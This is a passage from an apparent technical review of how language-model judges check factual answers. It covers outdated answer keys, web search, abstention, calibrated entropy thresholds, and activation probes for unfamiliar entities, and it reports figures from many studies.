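| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

Outdated answer keys are common for questions about changing facts, but they affect only a small share of each benchmark. They could still change which of two closely matched models scores higher, especially since the more up-to-date model loses more points. GPT-4o-mini gave the most current answers of the eight models tested. On 17 to 24% of the questions about changing facts, its answer was current but counted as wrong under the key, compared with 9 to 15% for the older Llama-2-7B.

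These percentages are probably too high. People checked 105 search results and found about one in ten wrong, and a wrong result usually makes a valid key look outdated.

The BoolQ figure is particularly doubtful. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 78% of BoolQ's questions about changing facts, and 64% of the keys to those questions were supposedly outdated. If both figures are right, the model was right and the key wrong on at least 42% of the questions, but Jiang and colleagues report only 17%. Either the figures come from different runs or the language model that compared the answers made many mistakes.

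An old judge would not notice that an old key is wrong, because both contain the same outdated fact. A newer judge might notice, but the swapped-key experiments would count overruling the key as an error. Whether a judge should follow the key therefore depends on which is more up to date, and a grading prompt that includes only the key does not show how old the key is.

### Keys that list too few answers

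A key can also be incomplete from the start. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested judges on answers to general-knowledge questions. Out of 624 answers, a judge given only the key accepted 5 wrong ones and rejected 66 right ones, mostly because the key was incomplete.

The researchers then drew a new sample of 998 answers from EVOUNA, a collection whose labels show whether each answer agrees with the key. Two people independently fact-checked 400 of them without seeing the key. From this, Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers marked wrong in the sample were right, and about 4% of those marked right were wrong. The labels were therefore much more reliable for answers marked right than for answers marked wrong.

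Some of these keys were outdated. One gave Cleveland as Ohio's largest city, so a judge rejected "Columbus". Others were too narrow. One question asked where in Australia the comic character Dame Edna Everage comes from. The key named Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne, so the judge rejected "Melbourne".

Feng and colleagues propose trusting the key when an answer matches it and otherwise consulting a short note drawn from Wikipedia, written by a model that doesn't see the answer. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge, this reduced the average error on right answers from 0.198 to 0.082 but increased the error on wrong answers from 0.027 to 0.073. For example, one loosely worded note led the judge to accept 9 as the Beaufort number for a gale, when the number in the key was 8. With GPT-6.1 Terra as the judge, the method was not clearly more accurate. On answers that EVOUNA had marked right,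 simply comparing the answer with the key worked better.

The sample contained equal numbers of answers marked right and wrong, so it included more answers that the key had missed than a typical test would. Still, the problem extends beyond trivia. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports that a judge of Korean legal answers had a false-rejection rate of 10.8%. Most of these errors occurred when the official answer was brief and the judge penalized an answer for giving more detail.

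Summaries are a more extreme case because a good summary leaves out most of an article's facts. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a judge used to detect errors in summaries had a balanced accuracy of 0.769 when given the article. With only a reference summary, its balanced accuracy was 0.552, about the same as the 0.565 it had with neither.

An answer key written by the judge doesn't add any facts the judge lacks. Like Krumdick and colleagues, *Do Before You Judge* (2025) finds that such a key makes grading worse when the judge's own answer is wrong.

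### When judges trust an incomplete record

Recent judges can trust an official source too much. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four models to find answers that cited an internet standard after a newer document had replaced it. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. In some runs, they also saw a line from a record of which documents were still in force. For 24 of the outdated citations, the researchers had deleted the replacement from the record, so the line wrongly listed the old document as in force.

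The table shows how many of the 24 errors each judge found.

| Judge | Documents only | With the incomplete record | With the record and a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The judges followed the official record even though other documents in the prompt gave good reason to doubt it, which is the opposite of GPT-4o's mistake in the swapped-key tests. Here, though, the evidence against the record was in the prompt rather than in the judge's memory. The judges missed errors even without a false statement in the record. When the line read "no replacement recorded", which was true, Gemini still found only 6 of the errors and GPT-5.5 found 10.

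Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost detections for every judge except Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 of 48 answers that cited older documents still in force, the same number as when it had no record. With the record but no warning, it had objected to none. The warning seems to have made the judges disregard the record instead of weighing it against the documents.

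Shah and colleagues also gave the judges the option of reporting that the record and the documents disagreed. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 errors, so its earlier failure to report conflicts was partly due to a reply format that didn't allow it. The other three judges used the option at most three times each.

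## Experiments in which the judge can search

A judge with web search can look up missing facts when it grades, including facts about events that happened after the answer key was written. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), search raised accuracy at checking claims by 27 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model and its settings. Earlier experiments found smaller gains, and in one of them search made a judge worse at recognizing true claims.

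### From an answer to a verdict

An early judge of this kind was the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which Jerry Wei and co-authors introduced in 2024 to grade long answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which adapts SAFE to medical and legal questions, outlines how it works. A language model takes these steps:

1. It splits the answer into individual facts.
2. It rewrites each fact so that it makes sense by itself, for example by replacing "she" with a name.
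3. It sets aside facts that are irrelevant to the question.
4. It writes Google queries about each remaining fact and reads the results.
5. It labels the fact supported or unsupported.

SAFE has no separate label for facts about which its search finds nothing, so a true fact about an obscure person can get the same label as a false one.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) traces some of SAFE's errors to its use of search snippets, the few lines of text that Google shows under each link. In one case, SAFE rejected a correct fact because it did not appear explicitly in the snippets. In another, it ran five queries, got repetitive and misleading snippets, and accepted the claim that the film *City of God* had received 50 Academy Award nominations. A rival method that ran one query and processed the top five results more carefully got both cases right and agreed better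 with human annotators overall.

Newer models can open the pages they find, but they often don't. *Retrieved but Not Read* gave models identical search results and found that they answered without opening any page in 2.6 to 76.0% of cases, depending on the model. Answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% for answers where the model opened a page and cited it. The gap was widest in sports, where the rates for open models were 20.2% and 2.1%. The models chose when to open a page, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

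Checking the citations would have exposed most of the out-of-date answers. In one set of questions, 27 of the 33 citations attached to out-of-date answers misrepresented their source, compared with 6 of the 694 attached to current answers.

Some recent judges follow a less rigid procedure than SAFE. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that keep a record of what they have established and make further checks before giving a verdict. It compares five of them on three benchmarks and finds uneven gains. But those benchmarks mostly test whether a judge can tell which of two answers people prefer, and the survey calls for separate tests of how reliably judges seek evidence.

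### A better prompt can rival a search tool

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) built a fact-checking tool from SAFE's steps, without the relevance check. They had GPT-4o-mini write two long answers to each question, then inserted factual errors into one. The judge was correct if it preferred the other answer, so guessing would be right half the time.

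| GPT-4o's instructions | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better text | 63% | 81% |
| ArenaHard prompt (detailed, and asks the judge to write its own answer first) | 78% | 80% |

Search added 18 points to the simple judge's score but only 2 to the score of the judge with detailed instructions. Without search, the detailed instructions added 15 points. GPT-4o had probably already learned many of the facts that were altered, but didn't check them when the prompt only asked for the better text. The experiment is weak evidence about facts a judge never learned, because a prompt can't replace a source for those.

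Three non-expert human annotators agreed with the correct choice 77% of the time when they picked a side. The best search-equipped judges did better. An obvious weakness of their tool is that it leaves the model to assess the search results and does not check whether the webpages are accurate.

The system also has to recognize when a search would help. Findeis and colleagues read 30 of its errors and found that it had chosen the wrong tool in nine. For instance, it sometimes checked facts when the better answer was the one that refused an unsafe request. In 18 of the 30, the judge was wrong both with and without tools.

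### More verdicts and more mistakes on AI-written news

Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, tested search on claims that were mostly false and often recent. They had two models write 92 news stories, each containing something untrue. Some described impossible events, such as the basketball player Kobe Bryant rejoining the Lakers in 2024, four years after his death. Others gave a real event the wrong date, place or participants. The researchers divided the stories into 1,337 claims by hand and checked each one themselves.

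In the search experiment, GPT-4o judged the 697 claims from its own stories. For each claim, it received up to five results from a Google search that used the claim itself as the query. In the table, a verdict counts as right even if GPT-4o's explanation was wrong.

| GPT-4o's response | True claims, no search | True claims, search | False claims, no search | False claims, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
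| Right verdict | 143 | 112 | 206 | 381 |
| Wrong verdict | 4 | 24 | 29 | 68 |
| No verdict | 18 | 29 | 297 | 83 |

Search reduced the share of claims without a verdict from 45% to 16% but raised the share of wrong verdicts from 4.7% to 13%. It helped only on false claims. With search, GPT-4o gave fewer right verdicts on true claims, wrongly rejected six times as many and abstained more often.

GPT-4o's acceptances were also less reliable with search. Of the claims it accepted, 17% (29 of 172) were false without search and 38% (68 of 180) were false with it. Both percentages would be lower on a test with fewer false claims, but the increase matters to anyone who uses such a judge to confirm a news report.

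The two runs also used different prompts, so search may not explain the whole change. The closed-book prompt included the date and an instruction to reply concisely. The search prompt included instructions to judge from the snippets and explain the reasoning, which may have encouraged GPT-4o to commit to a verdict.

Yao and colleagues attribute 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results, 27 to faulty reasoning and 10 to searches that returned nothing. One reasoning error concerned the claim that Aryna Sabalenka was the second seed at the 2024 Australian Open. GPT-4o began by calling the claim false, found that she was ranked second, and ended by calling it accurate. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a similar error that another search would not fix, in which the judge had all the evidence, concluded in writing that it refuted the claim, and then gave the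 wrong final answer.

Yao and colleagues first tested GPT-4o without search. It gave a wrong verdict, a wrong explanation or no verdict on 80% of claims from local news and 39% of claims from national news. At the lowest randomness setting, it abstained about equally often on claims about events (45%) and claims about lasting facts, such as Sabalenka's nationality (47%), but it was wrong more often on events (5.9% against 1.6%). When the researchers took the majority of five replies generated with more randomness, it abstained on 55% of events and 16% of lasting facts. The paper doesn't give separate search results for any of these groups, so it is unclear whether search narrowed the gaps.

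### Web search against curated evidence

Better evidence might prevent the errors that came from irrelevant results. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna and Yan, 2025) compared ordinary web search with a collection of evidence that the researchers had prepared. They gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated over 18 years. The models had to predict which of PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", each claim had received.

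According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, the models had macro-F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3 without search. Choosing among the six labels at random would score at most about 0.17, so some models did no better than guessing. Reasoning models gained only 0.06 on average.

Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models rarely found relevant sources. These results are weak given that PolitiFact's own articles about the claims were on the web. Unreliable sources don't explain this, because NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, classed nearly 99% of the sources as generally credible.

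The researchers then built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave each model the summaries most relevant to the claim. Macro-F1 more than tripled on average, and the best system's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

The summaries described the same fact-checks whose ratings the models had to predict, so they worked more like an answer key than ordinary evidence. The result suggests that models can use a professional fact-check well if one exists and the system finds it. It is much weaker evidence of how well models judge new claims. Most of the claims were older than the experiment, so Stanford also cautions that models could do worse on breaking news.

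### Finding the evidence, dating it and believing it

DeVerna and Yan's team concluded that the main limit is access to the right information, not reasoning about it. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, using 144 questions whose answers typically change within days or weeks. The models answered questions rather than grading answers, but a judge checking the same facts would also have to find current pages and choose between conflicting ones.

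GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% of the questions correctly from memory and 70.1% with OpenAI's search tool. With two outside search services, Tavily and DuckDuckGo, it scored 41.0% and 36.1%, so using a poorly matched search tool made it less accurate than answering from memory.

To find out why a model failed, Hu and colleagues first checked whether the search had returned the necessary evidence. If it had not, they checked whether the model's queries were at fault. In a separate test, they gave the model only the pages that contained the answer. If it then answered correctly, they added the other pages from the search and asked again.

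For GPT-5.4, 88.9% of the failures involved an error in using the evidence and 27.8% involved an error in finding it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. Some failures involved both errors because the researchers supplied any missing pages before testing whether the model could use the evidence, so a model could fail that test even if it had not seen the evidence in the original run. The search had found everything necessary in about 72% of GPT-5.4's failures and 77% of Gemini's, so the main conclusion does not depend on the percentages for errors in using the evidence.

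The two studies' results may differ mainly because of the quality of the context. A PolitiFact summary is short, relevant and written to settle the claim. A web search on a changing fact returns old and new versions together, and the model has to work out which one is current.

Hu and colleagues tested this directly by mixing the right pages with four kinds of misleading ones. One example concerns the record for Album of the Year wins at the Grammys:

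- An outdated page says that Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea are tied with four wins, which was true until February 2024.
- A page with the wrong scope says that Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists.
- A republished page repeats the old tie under a 2026 date.
- A fabricated page says that John Hanes holds the record with six.

The table shows the share of questions that each of two models answered correctly. In the "filter" columns, a model first assessed each page's relevance and reliability and discarded the poor ones.

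| Pages in the prompt | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-mini, filter | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-27B, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right pages only | 70.8% | – | 70.1% | – |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% | 62.5% | 63.9% | 64.6% |
| With outdated and wrong-scope pages | 55.6% | 52.8% | 61.8% | 58.3% |
| With all four kinds, web addresses visible | 43.1% | 57.6% | 43.1% | 59.0% |
| With all four kinds, web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 43.1% | 34.7% | 43.1% |

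Both models handled outdated pages fairly well when the pages showed their true dates, losing about six points. In that case, a model can choose the newest page. They lost much more when old claims carried new dates and invented claims looked like news.

The models relied heavily on these outward signs. When Hu and colleagues swapped the web addresses of correct and forged pages, accuracy fell by 23.6 points. Swapping the dates of correct and outdated pages lowered it by 7.3 points. Trusting a known source over an unknown one is sensible, but it can mislead a judge when a false report appears on a respectable site or a true one on an obscure site.

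Filtering recovered about half of the loss caused by forged pages when the addresses were visible. It helped little or not at all when the misleading pages were genuine but outdated or irrelevant, which is probably more common in ordinary searches.

Even when given only the right pages, both models missed about three in ten questions. Some of these misses may be due to errors in the answer key, because Hu and colleagues kept reference answers that they later found to be wrong. Most of those answers had gone out of date.

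### How much evidence a judge needs

A judge needs the passage that bears on the claim more than it needs a lot of text. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system replied that its sources did not give a price. A judge that saw only the reply found no error in three attempts. When it also saw the sources, it found that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

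On a benchmark of such claims and their sources, three judges had balanced accuracies of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Access to the source made a much larger difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

With only the most relevant 11% of the source text, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text. Adding ten irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors it found by only 2 to 5 percentage points. A plausible but wrong document did more damage, raising false objections from 12.4 to 20.9 per answer on answers that contained no errors.

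This helps explain why Yao and colleagues saw more false rejections. A search for a true claim may return pages about a similar event, and a judge that mistakes that event for the one in the claim will wrongly conclude that the pages contradict it.

### Why search helps least where judges need it most

Search would help a closed-book judge most with rare entities and recent events, but the web also has less information about them. A rare entity may have only one relevant page, or none, so a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret.

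In a hypothetical example, half of the claims about national events and half of those about local events are true. A search finds coverage of 95% of real national events but only 30% of real local ones, and it finds nothing for 95% of made-up events of either kind. When a search finds nothing, a claim about a national event is 95% likely to be false, but a claim about a local event is only 58% likely to be false. A judge that treats every empty search as proof of fabrication will make few mistakes on national news but many on local news.

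GPT-4o was too willing to give a verdict when a search found nothing. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, Google returned no results for 114 of the claims, but GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them. The researchers suspect that the prompt contributed, because it introduced a list of search snippets but the list was empty, which could suggest that the claim was false. In one case that they class as having no results, GPT-4o cited "the provided snippets" as reporting that the basketball player Paul George had retired.

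Specialist findings pose a related problem when the evidence is scattered across many papers. In the solar-cell study, for example, a few retrieved passages were not enough to verify a median.

A search for a new event may return many pages before anyone has established the facts. Early reports often copy one another, so five results can all come from a single source. They may also be wrong, and a corrected version can take time to outrank the original. The judge then has to decide which report to believe, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini failed most often at this step.

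Search results can also seem to support fabricated stories, because the stories usually contain real names and places. A search for Kobe Bryant's return to the Lakers will bring up many genuine pages about both. Yao and colleagues used each claim as its own query, which makes such matches likely, and GPT-4o's false acceptances rose from 29 to 68. Searching for contrary evidence, with a query such as "Kobe Bryant death", might catch more fabrications, but the judge must first flag the claim as doubtful. A judge that searches only when its confidence is low may never look up an outdated fact for which its confidence is high.

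## Tests of whether a judge can say it cannot tell

A judge that detects when it cannot check a claim can pass the claim to a search tool or a person. To get this behavior, evaluators can either offer the judge a verdict such as "cannot verify" or measure its uncertainty and discard every verdict where the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The second method doesn't rely on the judge choosing "cannot verify", but evaluators need claims with known answers to set the threshold.

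### Offering "cannot verify" as a verdict

Strong judges seldom choose "unknown" when they work closed-book. In *Rethinking LLM Verification*, Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) split 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions into about 8,000 claims, one for each possible answer. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 judged each claim true, false or unknown. Depending on the model and the question set, they ruled true or false on 97.9 to 100% of the claims.

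GPT-5.5 chose "unknown" most often on a set of 3,996 claims, where it did so only about 84 times. Compared with a run in which it had to choose true or false, it made about 40 fewer mistakes and gave about 44 fewer correct verdicts. Its abstentions were fairly well placed, since it would have been wrong on about half of those claims, but it still made about 400 mistakes. GPT-5.5 also gave a confidence level for each verdict. These levels scored 0.69 at separating correct verdicts from mistakes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

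A rare "unknown" can still be a useful trigger for a lookup. In another experiment on the same claims, GPT-5.5 first wrote out its reasoning and then used it to judge each claim. Whenever it answered "unknown", the system fetched definitions from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, and GPT-5.5 judged all the answers to that question again. Its accuracy rose from 92.0% to 96.2%.

In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested a similar option on legal citations. Each of 5,314 items showed a passage from an American court opinion that cites an earlier case, and the model had to choose which of five descriptions matched what the earlier case had decided. In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the correct description with one from another case, so that the right answer was a sixth option, "none". Six ordinary language models still picked a description in 38 to 86% of these items. In one item, the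 passage concerned whether a court should introduce a remedy that looks fairer in hindsight, and all six models picked a replacement about remedies sought too late.

Demir also tested four decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong description in 30% of the altered items, but it also answered "none" in 26% of the items that contained the correct description. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best ordinary model, picked a wrong description in 38% of the altered items and answered "none" in less than 8% of the others. Jev therefore made about 130 fewer wrong picks than Gemini on the altered items, but it incorrectly answered "none" in more than 650 additional cases on the others.

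The probabilities that the four decision models gave to "none" scored 0.73 to 0.89 at separating altered items from unaltered ones. A user can set a threshold on these probabilities according to how harmful a wrong citation would be, which isn't possible with a verdict alone. The task tests a model's ability to match a description to a passage more than its memory of the case, so the results are only indirect evidence of how a judge handles facts it never learned.

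### An abstention does not always come from the judge

A fact-checker can record an abstention even when its judge reached a verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* examined 33 claims on which a search-equipped fact-checker had abstained. The judge had declined to rule on 15 of them. It had reached a verdict on the other 18, but a validation rule meant to let users trace each verdict to a passage had overridden it. The rules lowered accuracy on this set of real-world claims from 71% to 65%. Judges with 27 billion and 122 billion parameters declined to rule on more claims with decisive evidence than a judge with 9 billion did.

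The wording of the prompt also affects whether a model abstains. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) compares true-or-false logic problems with and without an "unknown" option, and attributes some abstentions to the prompt. Model size may also matter. Pęzik and colleagues found that smaller models refused fewer questions about events after their cutoff, although they knew less about recent events. A small judge's verdict on recent news is therefore weak evidence that it knew the answer.

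### Measuring uncertainty and setting a threshold

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, developed a method that limits how often a judge's accepted verdicts are wrong. The judge reads a question and a candidate answer and replies "True" or "False". The method takes the probability *p* that the model assigned to "True" at that point and calculates the entropy:

entropy = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

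Entropy is 0.69 when the judge is evenly split and close to zero when it strongly favors either verdict. Two thresholds then decide what happens to each claim:

1. If the closed-book entropy is at or below the first threshold, the system accepts the closed-book verdict.
2. Otherwise, it searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks again. If the new entropy is at or below the second threshold, it accepts the new verdict.
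3. If the new entropy is also too high, it abstains and flags the claim for a person.

The table gives three invented claims with thresholds of 0.15 and 0.25.

| Claim | Probability of "True", closed-book | Entropy | Probability of "True", with search | Entropy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 0.13 | no search | – | accept "True" |
| B | 70% | 0.61 | 5% | 0.20 | accept "False" |
| C | 60% | 0.67 | 45% | 0.69 | abstain |

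A judge can be wrong even when its entropy is low. The judge Qwen3-14B accepted "Chad" as the answer to a question about which North African country has a plain green flag, and described the flag as a solid green rectangle. It corrected itself after a search found that Libya once had such a flag. If its closed-book entropy had been below the first threshold, the system would not have searched.

### How many correct verdicts it takes

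To set the thresholds, Badshah and colleagues run the judge on a calibration set, which is a sample of answers already known to be right or wrong. For any pair of thresholds, they count the accepted verdicts (*m*) and the mistakes among them (*w*). The observed error rate *w*/*m* may be low by luck, so they use the Clopper–Pearson upper bound instead. With 95% confidence, this is

upper bound = BetaInv(0.95; *w* + 1, *m* − *w*)

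where BetaInv gives a percentile of the beta distribution, here the 95th. In plain terms, it is the highest true error rate at which *w* or fewer mistakes in *m* verdicts would still happen 5% of the time. The method then picks the pair of thresholds that accepts the most verdicts while keeping this bound within the user's limit.

The simplest case is a calibration set with no mistakes among the accepted verdicts. Suppose the user wants at most 5% error. A judge with a true error rate of 5% would get *m* verdicts right in a row with probability 0.95^*m*. This probability first falls below 5% at 59 verdicts, where it is 4.8%, so certifying the limit with 95% confidence takes 59 accepted verdicts without a mistake. One mistake raises the number to 93. For a limit of 20%, 14 verdicts without a mistake are enough.

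### How many claims the judges could cover

Badshah and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 questions from each of four general-knowledge sets, using half of each set for calibration. Four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters judged answers by Qwen3-8B and by the stronger Llama-3.1-70B. The table shows the results for PopQA, the set that includes many obscure subjects, with an error limit of 20%. The first two columns of figures give each judge's accuracy when it judges every answer.

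| Answers by | Judge | Accuracy, closed-book | Accuracy, search | Coverage, closed-book | Coverage, both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | 47% | 84% | 4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 44% | 88% | 3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | 65% | 88% | 15% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 88% | 21% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-4B | 60% | 75% | 5% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-8B | 61% | 77% | 8% | 48% |
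| Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-14B | 66% | 77% | 15% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 77% | 12% | 77% |

Closed-book judges could certify only 3 to 21% of their verdicts on Qwen3-8B's answers, while judges with search could certify all of theirs. The full coverage came more from search than from the entropy score. With search, every judge was already right more than 80% of the time, so the system could meet the error limit by accepting every verdict.

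The stronger model's answers are a better test of the score, because search alone left the judges slightly short of 80%. To meet the limit, Qwen3-14B had to abstain on 23% of the answers. Qwen3-4B was only two points less accurate but had to abstain on 65%, so its entropy was evidently a poor guide to which of its verdicts were wrong.

At a limit of 5%, coverage was close to zero in most settings and no higher than 21% for any judge on any of the four sets, because even the verdicts the judges were most certain about contained too many mistakes. However, entropy doesn't use all the information in the model. When Badshah and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the calibration set to predict whether its own verdicts were correct, its coverage at the 5% limit rose from zero to 71% on PopQA but fell from 12% to zero on TriviaQA.

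### A search prompt with no search results

Badshah and colleagues attribute the gain in coverage to evidence from the web, but one of their own control tests makes this doubtful. In that test, the second step used the search prompt but left the space for results empty. The table shows Qwen3-8B's coverage when it judged its own answers at a limit of 20%.

| Second step | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
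| None (closed-book only) | 59% | 5% |
| Judge reconsiders its own verdict | 60% | 7% |
| Search prompt, no results | 83% | 57% |
| Search prompt with results | 100% | 74% |

On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two or more facts, the empty search prompt produced 52 of the 69 points of improvement. The paper doesn't explain why. Perhaps the judge became more willing to reject answers when the prompt contained no support for them, and many of Qwen3-8B's answers were wrong.

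If so, the result shows a weakness in the method's guarantee. The method limits the error rate across all accepted verdicts together, not separately for false rejections and false acceptances. If 85% of the candidate answers are wrong, a judge that rejects everything with full confidence has an error rate of 15%. It meets a 20% limit with complete coverage, even though it rejects every correct answer. A user who cares about true claims on obscure subjects would need a separate limit on false rejections of those claims.

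### Does the guarantee hold for new events?

The guarantee depends on new claims resembling the calibration set. Claims about events after the judge's cutoff may break this assumption, because outdated beliefs produce confident mistakes. Suppose a judge has a true error rate of 5% on the verdicts it accepts. If a fifth of its accepted verdicts later concern facts that have changed, and it gets 80% of those wrong, its overall error rate rises to 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 80%, or 20%, and the increase does not show in its entropy.

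Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches for two of the question sets about three months later. Fewer than half of the results were the same pages, but the error rates stayed within the limits. The questions were the same and most asked about old facts, so the test shows that the thresholds can still work when search results change, but it doesn't show whether they work when the facts change. Badshah and colleagues state that a new task, judge or model to be judged requires recalibration.

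The guarantee also applies strictly to thresholds chosen in advance, but the method tries every pair of thresholds and keeps the best. Some pairs look safe by luck, and a search through many pairs tends to find them. With 1,000 calibration claims, there can be a million pairs. A standard correction divides the permitted 5% chance of failure by the number of pairs. In the simplest case, this raises the required number of verdicts without a mistake from 59 to 328.

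With the correction, Qwen3-8B's coverage of its own answers at the 20% limit stayed at 100% on PopQA but fell from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA and from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions. Badshah and colleagues consider the correction too strict because neighboring thresholds accept almost the same claims. Without it, the average error over 100 random splits of the data stayed within the limit for every judge and question set, but that doesn't prove that 95% of the splits met the limit.

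Another weakness is the labels, which a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, assigned by comparing answers with the answer keys. When the researchers required an exact match instead, Qwen3-14B's coverage on Natural Questions at a limit of 15% fell from 56% to zero. If a key were outdated or incomplete, the method would certify that answers match the key, not that they are true.

All four judges were small by current standards. A leading model would get more of the answers right and could probably cover more claims, but the method works only with models whose internal probabilities are available.

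An earlier method, described in *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), gives a similar guarantee for comparisons of two chatbot replies. Cheap judges compare the replies and pass uncertain cases to stronger models. On data where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people, the system guaranteed more than 80% agreement while ruling on almost 80% of the comparisons. However, the guarantee covers only agreement with human preferences, and people can prefer a reply that contains a false claim.

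### Internal signals of an unfamiliar name

A judge's internal activations may reveal a lack of knowledge that its verdicts do not. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found activation patterns that indicate whether a model recognizes a name, such as an athlete's or a film's. Altering these patterns could make the model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent facts about unknown ones when it would otherwise have refused to answer.

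A model's internal activity can show very accurately whether it is familiar with a name. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four Polish models about athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous names, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones in each category. Simple measures of how concentrated the model's activity was before it began to answer scored 0.95 to 1.00 at separating famous names from invented ones, and 0.96 to 1.00 at separating famous names from obscure real ones. The measures therefore detect familiarity, and a low reading does not mean that a name is invented.

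The models hardly used this information. Brzezinka collected 2,520 answers about the athletes, two-thirds of which concerned obscure or invented people. Only two were refusals and one was hedged. The result shows that a model can carry a clear signal of unfamiliarity and still answer without expressing doubt. A judge might behave differently, since it can reject a claim about an unknown person without inventing anything.

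Whether a model declines also depends on what the question asks. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models 15 kinds of question about invented entities, such as which instrument a musician played. The models were more likely to make up an answer to a question when the relation it asked about was more "linear" (correlation between 0.58 and 0.84), which roughly means that one fixed formula can turn the model's representation of a subject into its representation of the answer. A test that asks only one kind of question could therefore overstate or understate how often a model abstains.

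### Probes for invented entities

Other researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on a model's activations to detect false details. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had models write long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet checked these details with web search, and the researchers trained the probes on its labels. On text by Llama-3.3-70B, a simple probe scored 0.87 at separating supported details from unsupported ones, and a version that also adjusted the model scored 0.90. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, scored 0.71.

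A probe that read one model's activations could also detect false details in text written by other models, which is what a judge has to do. The probes add almost no computation because they use activations that the model already computes.

The labels limit what these scores show about rare facts. Obeso and colleagues, like SAFE, gave the same label to details that the search contradicted and details on which it found too little, so a probe trained on these labels might learn to flag true but obscure details. The labels also contained ordinary errors. A human checker agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. In a separate test, Claude's procedure found 81% of the planted mistakes but also flagged 16% of the details that nobody had changed.

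### A familiar name with an unfamiliar claim

Recognizing a name is much easier for a model than knowing facts about the person. In Brzezinka's study, the smallest model separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but it answered consistently and fully correctly about none of the 42 famous ones. The largest model did so for 19. In a typical mistake, a model correctly identified the footballer Robert Lewandowski but credited him with a world championship he never won.

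The familiarity signal helped little with such mistakes. For the famous athletes, Brzezinka's measures of concentrated activity separated correct answers from wrong ones no better than a simple measure of uncertainty about the first word. A trained probe reached 0.93 on the largest model but gave inconsistent results on the others. Sampling five answers and comparing their meanings worked better, with scores of up to 0.87, though it was worse than the activity measures at detecting invented names. A judge may therefore need one signal for unfamiliar subjects and another for doubtful claims about familiar ones.

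Familiarity could also mislead a judge. According to *Popular but Wrong* (2025), models that lack the answer to a question tend to name something better known than the right answer, or something that often appears alongside the question's subject. For example, a model may name a famous director when asked who directed a little-known film. A judge that treated familiar names as a sign of correctness would then be more confident in the wrong answer than in the right one.

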